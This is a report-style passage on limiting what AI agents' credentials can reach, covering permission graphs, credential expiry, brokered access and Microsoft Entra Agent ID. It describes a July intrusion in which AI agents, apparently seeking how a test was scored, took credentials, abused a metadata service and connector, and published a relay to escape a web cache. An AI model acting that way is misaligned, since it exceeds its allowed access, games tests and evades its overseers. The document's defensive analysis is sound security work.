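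Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, checked MulVAL's predictions against the results of real attacks. Two teams of Swedish security specialists spent two days attacking 199 virtual machines in eight fictitious organizations, using only publicly known methods. The researchers gave MulVAL the network's configuration and the output of a commercial scanner that looks for software flaws.

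| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Attackers took full control | Attackers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The attackers took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL had ruled out, but only 8% of those it had predicted they could take over. If the prediction is used as a limit on what attackers can reach, the serious errors are the 34 machines they took over despite its ruling them out. The 74 machines they were predicted to take over but didn't may not be errors, since they might have succeeded with more time or different methods.

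The scanner had missed the flaw that the attackers used on each of the 34 machines. Adding the missing flaws by hand corrected only seven of the predictions. MulVAL also treated any flaw exploited from outside as giving only an ordinary user's access, although these flaws gave full control. With both mistakes fixed, it predicted all 40 successful attacks. It also predicted all 40 if the researchers counted any ability to run code as a successful attack, but then it also marked most of the machines that had survived as vulnerable.

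These figures come from one tool and one scanner, run on unusually outdated machines. A company's own permission records may be more accurate than a scanner's list of flaws. The main problem was the input rather than the calculation. MulVAL had wrong information about what flaws gave an attacker, and no information about some of them.

Nor could any scanner have listed the faults that agents discovered in July, because nobody had reported them yet.

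### Assuming that a service falls

One way to allow for unknown faults is to assume that an intruder can take over any service the agent can call, and to add everything that service can access to the agent's reachable set. *AI Identity* (2026) gives a reason to do this for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Such a server may hold the permissions for many tools, so whoever takes it over gets all of them.

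Suppose that the build assistant reads its source code through a code host that stores 60 repositories. It reads the test results and the build log through a log service that stores 40 such files. With the deployment token, it can also call the build server. Not counting the code host and log service themselves, and assuming that the other files contain no credentials, the set changes as follows:

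| Repair | Resources reached through known arrows | Resources reached if callable services may fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 102 |
| The build server keeps jobs away from stored passwords | 4 | 102 |
| The company moves the backup password off the server | 4 | 101 |
| The company revokes the token | 3 | 100 |

The two middle repairs look equally good in the ordinary calculation. But an intruder who controls the build server can ignore its rule about passwords and still can't steal a password that isn't stored there. Assuming that the intruder has this control therefore helps the company choose between a barrier that depends on a program working correctly and one that doesn't.

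It also makes a well-chosen credential look bad. After the company revokes the token, the assistant can access exactly the three files it needs, but the calculation counts half the company's resources as reachable. Even 100 may be too low. If the build server runs whatever code the code host sends it, an intruder who controls the host can add a malicious program to the next build. That program would give the intruder access to the server and, if the backup password is still there, to the customer database.

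If the company also assumes that every service those services can call may be compromised, the set could soon include nearly everything. Ou and colleagues avoid this by limiting the number of faults they assume. MulVAL can add a hypothetical fault to each program in turn and recalculate, then do the same for every pair of programs. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of software, checking the faults one at a time took 12 seconds and checking every pair took 273 seconds. The work grows quickly as more simultaneous faults are allowed, because 20 kinds of software form 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three.

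A company can ask how many new faults an intruder would need to reach the customer database. At Hugging Face, one assumed fault in the dataset loader would have put the clusters in a worker's reachable set, if the graph included the credentials stored along the way. For an ordinary agent, the company might forbid any path that needs no new fault and allow one-fault paths only if the damage would be limited.

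This assumption doesn't cover a forgotten password in a file. The company could assume that any file might contain a password, but it would also have to guess which account the password opens. If it allowed for every account, every credential that can read a file would count as reaching everything, so searching the files for passwords is more useful.

### What the number depends on

A calculated reachable set limits what an agent can reach only under the assumptions used to calculate it. The statement "The build assistant can reach five resources" is incomplete unless the company also says which kinds of arrow it included, when it last searched the logs, which programs it trusted to refuse requests, and how many new faults it allowed for. Changing the number of new faults allowed for raised the total from five to 102 without any change to the assistant or its credential.

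People who prefer practical exploitability can't use this as an argument for it if they estimate it path by path. A path that nobody has drawn gets no estimate, which in effect sets its chance at zero. In the earlier example, the company left the backup password on the build server because it estimated a 0.1% yearly chance that the known path would be exploited. If an undiscovered path through the same password has a 5% chance, the real total is about 5.1%, and the expected loss is about $102,000, about ten times the cost of the repair.

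Exploitability has the advantage that a company can also estimate it without a graph, by hiring testers or running agents against the database and counting how often they get in. This count includes successes by routes that nobody had drawn. Failed attempts may justify a lower estimate, but they can't show that the database is unreachable. A single success by an unknown route proves that the calculated set was too small and shows the company which arrow to add to the graph.

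## What a reachability limit would require of an agent's credential

The invented company has three obvious ways to close the build assistant's path. It can remove the deployment token from the log, give the assistant its own account, or move the backup account's password to a machine that doesn't run build jobs.

| Change | Resources the assistant can reach | What it can reach beyond its job |
|---|---|---|
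| None | 5 | Build server, customer database |
| Own account with the same three permissions | 5 | Build server, customer database |
| Backup password moved | 4 | Build server |
| Token revoked | 3 | Nothing |

A separate account doesn't shrink the set, because the token works for anyone who presents it. The account does let the company see which agent did what and switch the assistant off without disturbing anyone else. Deleting the token from the log is weaker than revoking it, since a copy may survive in an older log or a developer's notes.

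Revoking the token is the best repair for the assistant, but perhaps not for the company as a whole. Suppose 40 accounts can read the log, another 25 have permission to start jobs on the build server, and the backup account can read 12 databases. Each of the 65 accounts can then reach all 12 databases, for a total of 780 account-database pairs. Revoking the token removes access for 480 of those pairs, while moving the password removes it for all 780.

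The password is a choke point, meaning a permission, account or credential through which many permission paths pass. If m accounts lead to a choke point and n resources lie beyond it, removing it can disconnect as many as m × n account-resource pairs. Closing the same paths at the resources instead would take 12 changes and would also stop the backups.

Moving the password off a build server brings the full benefit only if there is no other path to it. If the same people can use a second build server that has a copy, moving the first copy achieves nothing. The machine that receives the password also becomes a choke point, although it is easier to guard if it accepts no jobs.

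### What each measure limits

Security teams have several standard ways to restrict a credential, and they limit different things.

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One identity per task | How many permissions one account combines | Credentials the agent finds along the way |
| Short expiry | How long a copied credential works | Anything an agent can finish in that time |
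| Expected machine or network only | Where a credential works | Use from the expected place |
| No shared credentials | How many systems one theft opens | Separate keys stored together |
| A service that acts for the agent | What the agent can do with a key it never sees | Whatever the service will do on request |

Expiry limits an agent less than it limits a person. The shortest lifetime for temporary credentials on Amazon's cloud is 900 seconds, according to Delinea. An agent that tries one option every ten seconds gets 90 trials in that time. The five-step search described earlier, with 20 options at each step and immediate confirmation, can take up to 100 trials, but only about one search in 1,600 needs more than 90. A person who needs 15 minutes per trial would get one attempt before the credential expired.

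An agent may also get a new credential, with a new time limit, at each step. At Hugging Face the agents had the cluster issue them new tokens, which lasted 24 hours.

Expiry works much better on credentials that people have left behind. If the deployment token had expired an hour after the release that printed it, the copy the assistant found in the log would have been useless. Short lifetimes can remove many latent paths, even though they barely slow down a search in progress.

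Limits on where a credential can be used from would have caught some of the July activity. The agents presented a node's genuine credentials from two outside hosting companies, and they enrolled most of their 181 devices in the private network from an outside sandbox. Delinea, which sells software that checks where credentials are used from, says that nothing on the path was doing so. But the agents also controlled machines inside Hugging Face and could have tried sending some of the same requests from there. The build assistant is even harder to stop because it always works from inside the company. A rule that accepts the token from anywhere on the company's network wouldn't stop it, so the rule would have to accept the token only from the release team's machines.

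The last measure, often called brokered access, puts another program between the agent and its credential. The company could write a small service that accepts a build number, reruns that build with fixed settings and returns the result. The service would hold the token, and the assistant could neither read it nor choose what the job does. The company would then rely on the behavior of a simple program it can inspect, as Miller recommended, instead of on the assistant's.

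But the July intrusion went through two services of this general type, Artifactory and Hugging Face's connector. The connector gave its complete list of destinations to a single short-lived client. Unless a broker will do much less than its key allows, it adds a choke point without reducing the reachable set.

### Repairs after the July intrusion

OpenAI's repairs in early July closed only the routes that agents had used through Artifactory, so the agents could still find others. Its later plan sets a reachability limit for one outcome, internet access. OpenAI now prohibits high-risk workloads from having "direct or transitive" internet access, which rules out routes through other services as well as an open connection.

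OpenAI enforces it with one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster. It designed them assuming that an intruder may take over any single workload, service or machine, including through an unreported flaw.

High-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies cached web pages. OpenAI considers live fetching only for other workloads, case by case. An incident on May 26 supports this distinction. Some agents had access to an earlier web cache that could contact outside sites. They found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens, used one to publish a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform, and sent a Google search through it. A cache gives an agent no such route as long as no request can make it fetch something new.

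OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack its research systems, and it wants this testing to become continuous. As of its August report, its existing security teams were still running the first assessments. Such tests should help find arrows missing from a permission graph, since an agent that escapes has shown that one exists.

Hugging Face's main repair was to replace credentials, first the ones the agents had taken and then others as a precaution. By Delinea's account, the replacements eventually covered clusters the agents had never entered, and Hugging Face also wiped and rebuilt a core cluster. Delinea thinks the scale was unavoidable because long-lived shared credentials made it impossible to prove what the agents hadn't reached.

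Replacing a key locks out anyone who copied the old one, but if the new key is kept in the same place, the next intruder can use it to reach the same systems. Hugging Face made two other repairs that do shrink the reachable set. It stopped all its workloads from reading the cloud metadata service, which had given any compromised worker its node's identity. It also adopted stricter admission controls, the rules that decide which programs may start in a cluster. Before July, no such rule had rejected programs configured to have control of the machine they ran on.

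Delinea calls the metadata block the most effective single way to break the attack chain, and says it requires only a configuration change. The block might not have been enough alone, because by OpenAI's account of the intrusion, an agent used a worker's own token to read the connector's credential, which would have bypassed the block. Hugging Face shut the connector down and is rebuilding it.

### Microsoft's accounts for agents

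Entra is Microsoft's service for managing an organization's accounts and permissions. Its Agent ID feature gives AI agents a separate type of account, with restrictions that don't apply to people or ordinary programs. Microsoft doesn't let an agent hold the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, or join groups that confer such roles. Even an administrator can't grant an agent certain permissions, including permission to change every user account or manage every application. An early version of Microsoft's list of blocked permissions had 59 entries.

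Microsoft's list blocks permissions by name, so it limits which permissions an agent holds more reliably than it limits what the agent can do. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) describes an attempt to give an agent 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944. Compass Security rated six of the allowed permissions as dangerous. One lets an agent add credentials to other applications, which is much of the danger of the blocked permission to manage applications. Another lets an agent assign administrator roles to other accounts, so an agent that can't be a Global Administrator could still give that role to another account.

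Other permission paths remain open too. Microsoft says that agents can hold only lower-privileged roles, but its list of permitted roles includes the administrator roles for email and for SharePoint, where many organizations keep their documents. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, has a separate system of roles, and Compass Security found no restriction on assigning these to agents, including the Owner role. Microsoft sensibly advises assigning an Azure role only for the specific resource an agent needs, but this leaves the limit up to each administrator.

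Agent ID also assigns permissions to each agent's own identity, but the credential belongs to a "blueprint", a template that many agents may share. Suppose a company runs 20 agents from one blueprint, and each can reach three resources that the others can't. Whoever steals the blueprint's credential can act as any of the agents and reach all 60 resources. The thief can also create new agents under the blueprint. Some permissions pass from the blueprint to its agents without appearing on the agents' own records, so a graph built from those records alone would be missing arrows.

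The rules about who may administer agents matter for the same reason. Compass Security ran about 460 tests of who could alter these accounts, and 60 succeeded. The owner of a blueprint could make every change Compass tried on it, including adding a credential, so the path to 20 agents may begin at one employee's account. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a flaw, since fixed, that let people with the role for administering agents take over accounts unrelated to agents.

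Microsoft has repeatedly tightened and loosened these limits. In early 2026, a Microsoft post explained that the service didn't check an agent's device when deciding whether to give it a token. According to Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of documentation changes, later guidance for agents that act as users includes conditions on device and network location. The log also records that Microsoft dropped its ban on giving agents custom roles, and that access policies aimed at agents don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in person. In that case the person's policies apply, so a company that wants an origin limit has to include it in both the policies for agents and the policies for people.

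None of these restrictions would cut the build assistant's path. Its new account would have permission to read three files, a permission Microsoft has no reason to block, and one of those files would still contain a working token for a server that Entra may not control.

Microsoft's guidance addresses the token indirectly by recommending managed identities, where the platform supplies a program's credential automatically and nobody has to store one. A release script using one would have had no long-lived token to print. Microsoft also advises companies to give every agent its own identity and to keep separate credentials for testing and production.

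Official US guidance is more general. In SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls, NIST asks organizations to allow users, and processes acting for them, only the access their tasks require. This plainly covers agents, but it limits authorized access, which is closer to what Miller and Shapiro call permission than to what they call authority. An auditor could therefore reasonably pass the assistant after checking only its three permissions.

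### The 96% of permissions that nobody uses

One shortcut is to remove permissions an account hasn't used recently. Supporters often cite the 96% in the title of Cyera's joint study with Oso, a company that sells access control software. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which covers 3.6 billion permissions, uses 96% both for the share of permissions that went unused and for the share of workers who did nothing in most applications.

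The two uses of the 4% figure are hard to reconcile. The few active workers used only 17% of their permissions, so if every worker had the same number of permissions, the share of all permissions used would be 4% of 17%, or about 0.7%. For that share to be 4%, the active workers would need to hold almost a quarter of all permissions. That is possible, since active workers may well have more access, but Oso doesn't say so.

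It also matters what counts as one permission. According to an earlier version of Oso's report, the right to read a type of record is one permission, however many records it covers. Someone who is allowed to read 500 sales records and opens one has used 100% of that permission. Oso measures the records separately, and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive records available to them. The sample consists of human workers at companies that already buy access-management tools, so it provides little direct evidence about agents.

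Even an exact figure wouldn't show that the unused permissions were unnecessary. Suppose an account needs a certain permission for one day each year, perhaps to complete the year-end accounts or restore a lost database. A 90-day window that starts at a random time has about a 75% chance of missing that day. If it did, a company that deleted every permission unused in the window would remove this one, and would discover the mistake when somebody urgently needed it.

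Unused permissions are also a poor guide to reachability. The build assistant uses all three of its permissions every day, so removing unused ones would leave its path to the customer database open. Oso advises starting agents with read-only access and treating such access as a lower priority than the power to change or delete things. This limits accidental damage well, but read access can also open paths to other systems. The assistant's path starts with permission to read a log, and inside Hugging Face the agents gained most of their access by reading credentials.

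### What tight limits cost

Some repairs, like revoking the token, don't limit an agent's work, but others make it less useful. If the company filters anything that looks like a key out of its logs, the filter will probably also hide some of the long identifiers that builds print, and the assistant may need one of them to explain a failure. Oso describes companies that give agents an employee's broad access and then restrict the agents until they are useless.

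A narrow credential also leads to more requests for exceptions. If the assistant needs something outside its normal access in 2% of its 10,000 builds, and a person spends ten minutes on each request, the requests take about 33 hours a year, which is tolerable. With 50 such agents, they take about 1,670 hours, or most of one person's working year, and approvers will review requests less carefully as the number grows.

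The credentials also need upkeep. Microsoft advises companies to replace certificates at least once a year, look for abandoned agents every quarter, and have a responsible person confirm every 6 to 12 months that each agent is still needed. For 50 agents, that comes to 200 quarterly checks and between 50 and 100 confirmations a year, on top of recalculating the reachable sets whenever somebody changes a permission. Software can do some of this. Microsoft is testing a policy that disables an agent's identity after 90 days without activity and deletes it after 455, but it would also disable an agent that is needed only once a year, such as one that prepares the annual accounts.

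### A mixed rule

A company could avoid much of this cost by being strict only about the outcomes it can't afford. Such a rule would have three parts:

1. The company lists its severe outcomes, such as somebody copying the whole customer database or taking control of every account.
2. No agent's credential may have a path to a severe outcome, however difficult the path looks. A path still counts if it needs one new fault in a service the agent can call.
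3. The company ranks all other repairs by the expected loss they prevent per dollar, and stops when a repair costs more than it saves.

For the build assistant, part 2 requires the company to revoke the token, which closes the known path. The company also has to move the backup password, because an intruder who took over the code host could still reach it through the build server.

Part 3 covers the rest. In this invented list, the company would make the first two repairs and leave the last.

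| Repair | Yearly chance of loss | Loss | Loss prevented per year | Yearly cost | Prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a test server | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | 5.0 |
| Replace a shared wiki password | 30% | $4,000 | $1,200 | $600 | 2.0 |
| Separate two reporting accounts | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | $2,000 | 0.2 |

Caution is one reason to switch methods for severe outcomes. Another is that when the possible loss is large enough, nobody can measure the probability that an exploitability limit depends on. A $10,000 repair that protects something worth $200 million pays for itself if the yearly chance of loss is at least 0.005%. To show with 95% confidence that the true chance is lower, a company would need about 60,000 years without a loss, or one year without a loss across 60,000 similar systems. For the $2 million customer database, it would need 600 years or systems.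 For a $1,000 repair to something worth $5,000, the threshold is 20%, and about 14 years or systems would be enough. When the loss is too large for the probability to be measured, the company might as well act on the path's existence.

People who favor reachability everywhere would object that the list of severe outcomes reflects what the company values. The agents in July were looking for clues about how a test was scored, which Hugging Face had little reason to put on such a list. They did most of the damage while trying to reach those clues. Part 2 covers that damage if the list includes control of the systems along the way, as it surely should for the clusters. It doesn't cover a series of small losses that add up to a large one, or a path nobody has mapped.

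Proponents of exploitability object that part 2 sets no upper limit on cost, so a company would have to spend $1 million to close a path that might never be used. Departments also have an incentive to call their own systems severe to get their repairs done first, and a network like the one Dunagan and colleagues mapped might have too many severe paths to close in a year. The company could use exploitability to decide which of those to close first, as long as it doesn't leave the others open indefinitely. Some exceptions on grounds of cost are probably unavoidable, but each one relies on the guess about probability that the rule was meant to avoid.

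Some agents also need the resource that the rule protects. For example, a customer service agent has to open customer records. The company can allow this by defining the severe outcome as copying the whole database, and giving the agent a service that returns one record at a time and stops after a set number. The company then depends on the service to enforce that limit.

Monitoring also doesn't count toward meeting Part 2. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read its agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that judgment afterward, and Hugging Face couldn't read the agents' reasoning. Even when monitoring detects a problem, stopping the agent takes time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detection, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30.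 An agent that tries something every ten seconds can make 360 attempts in that hour.
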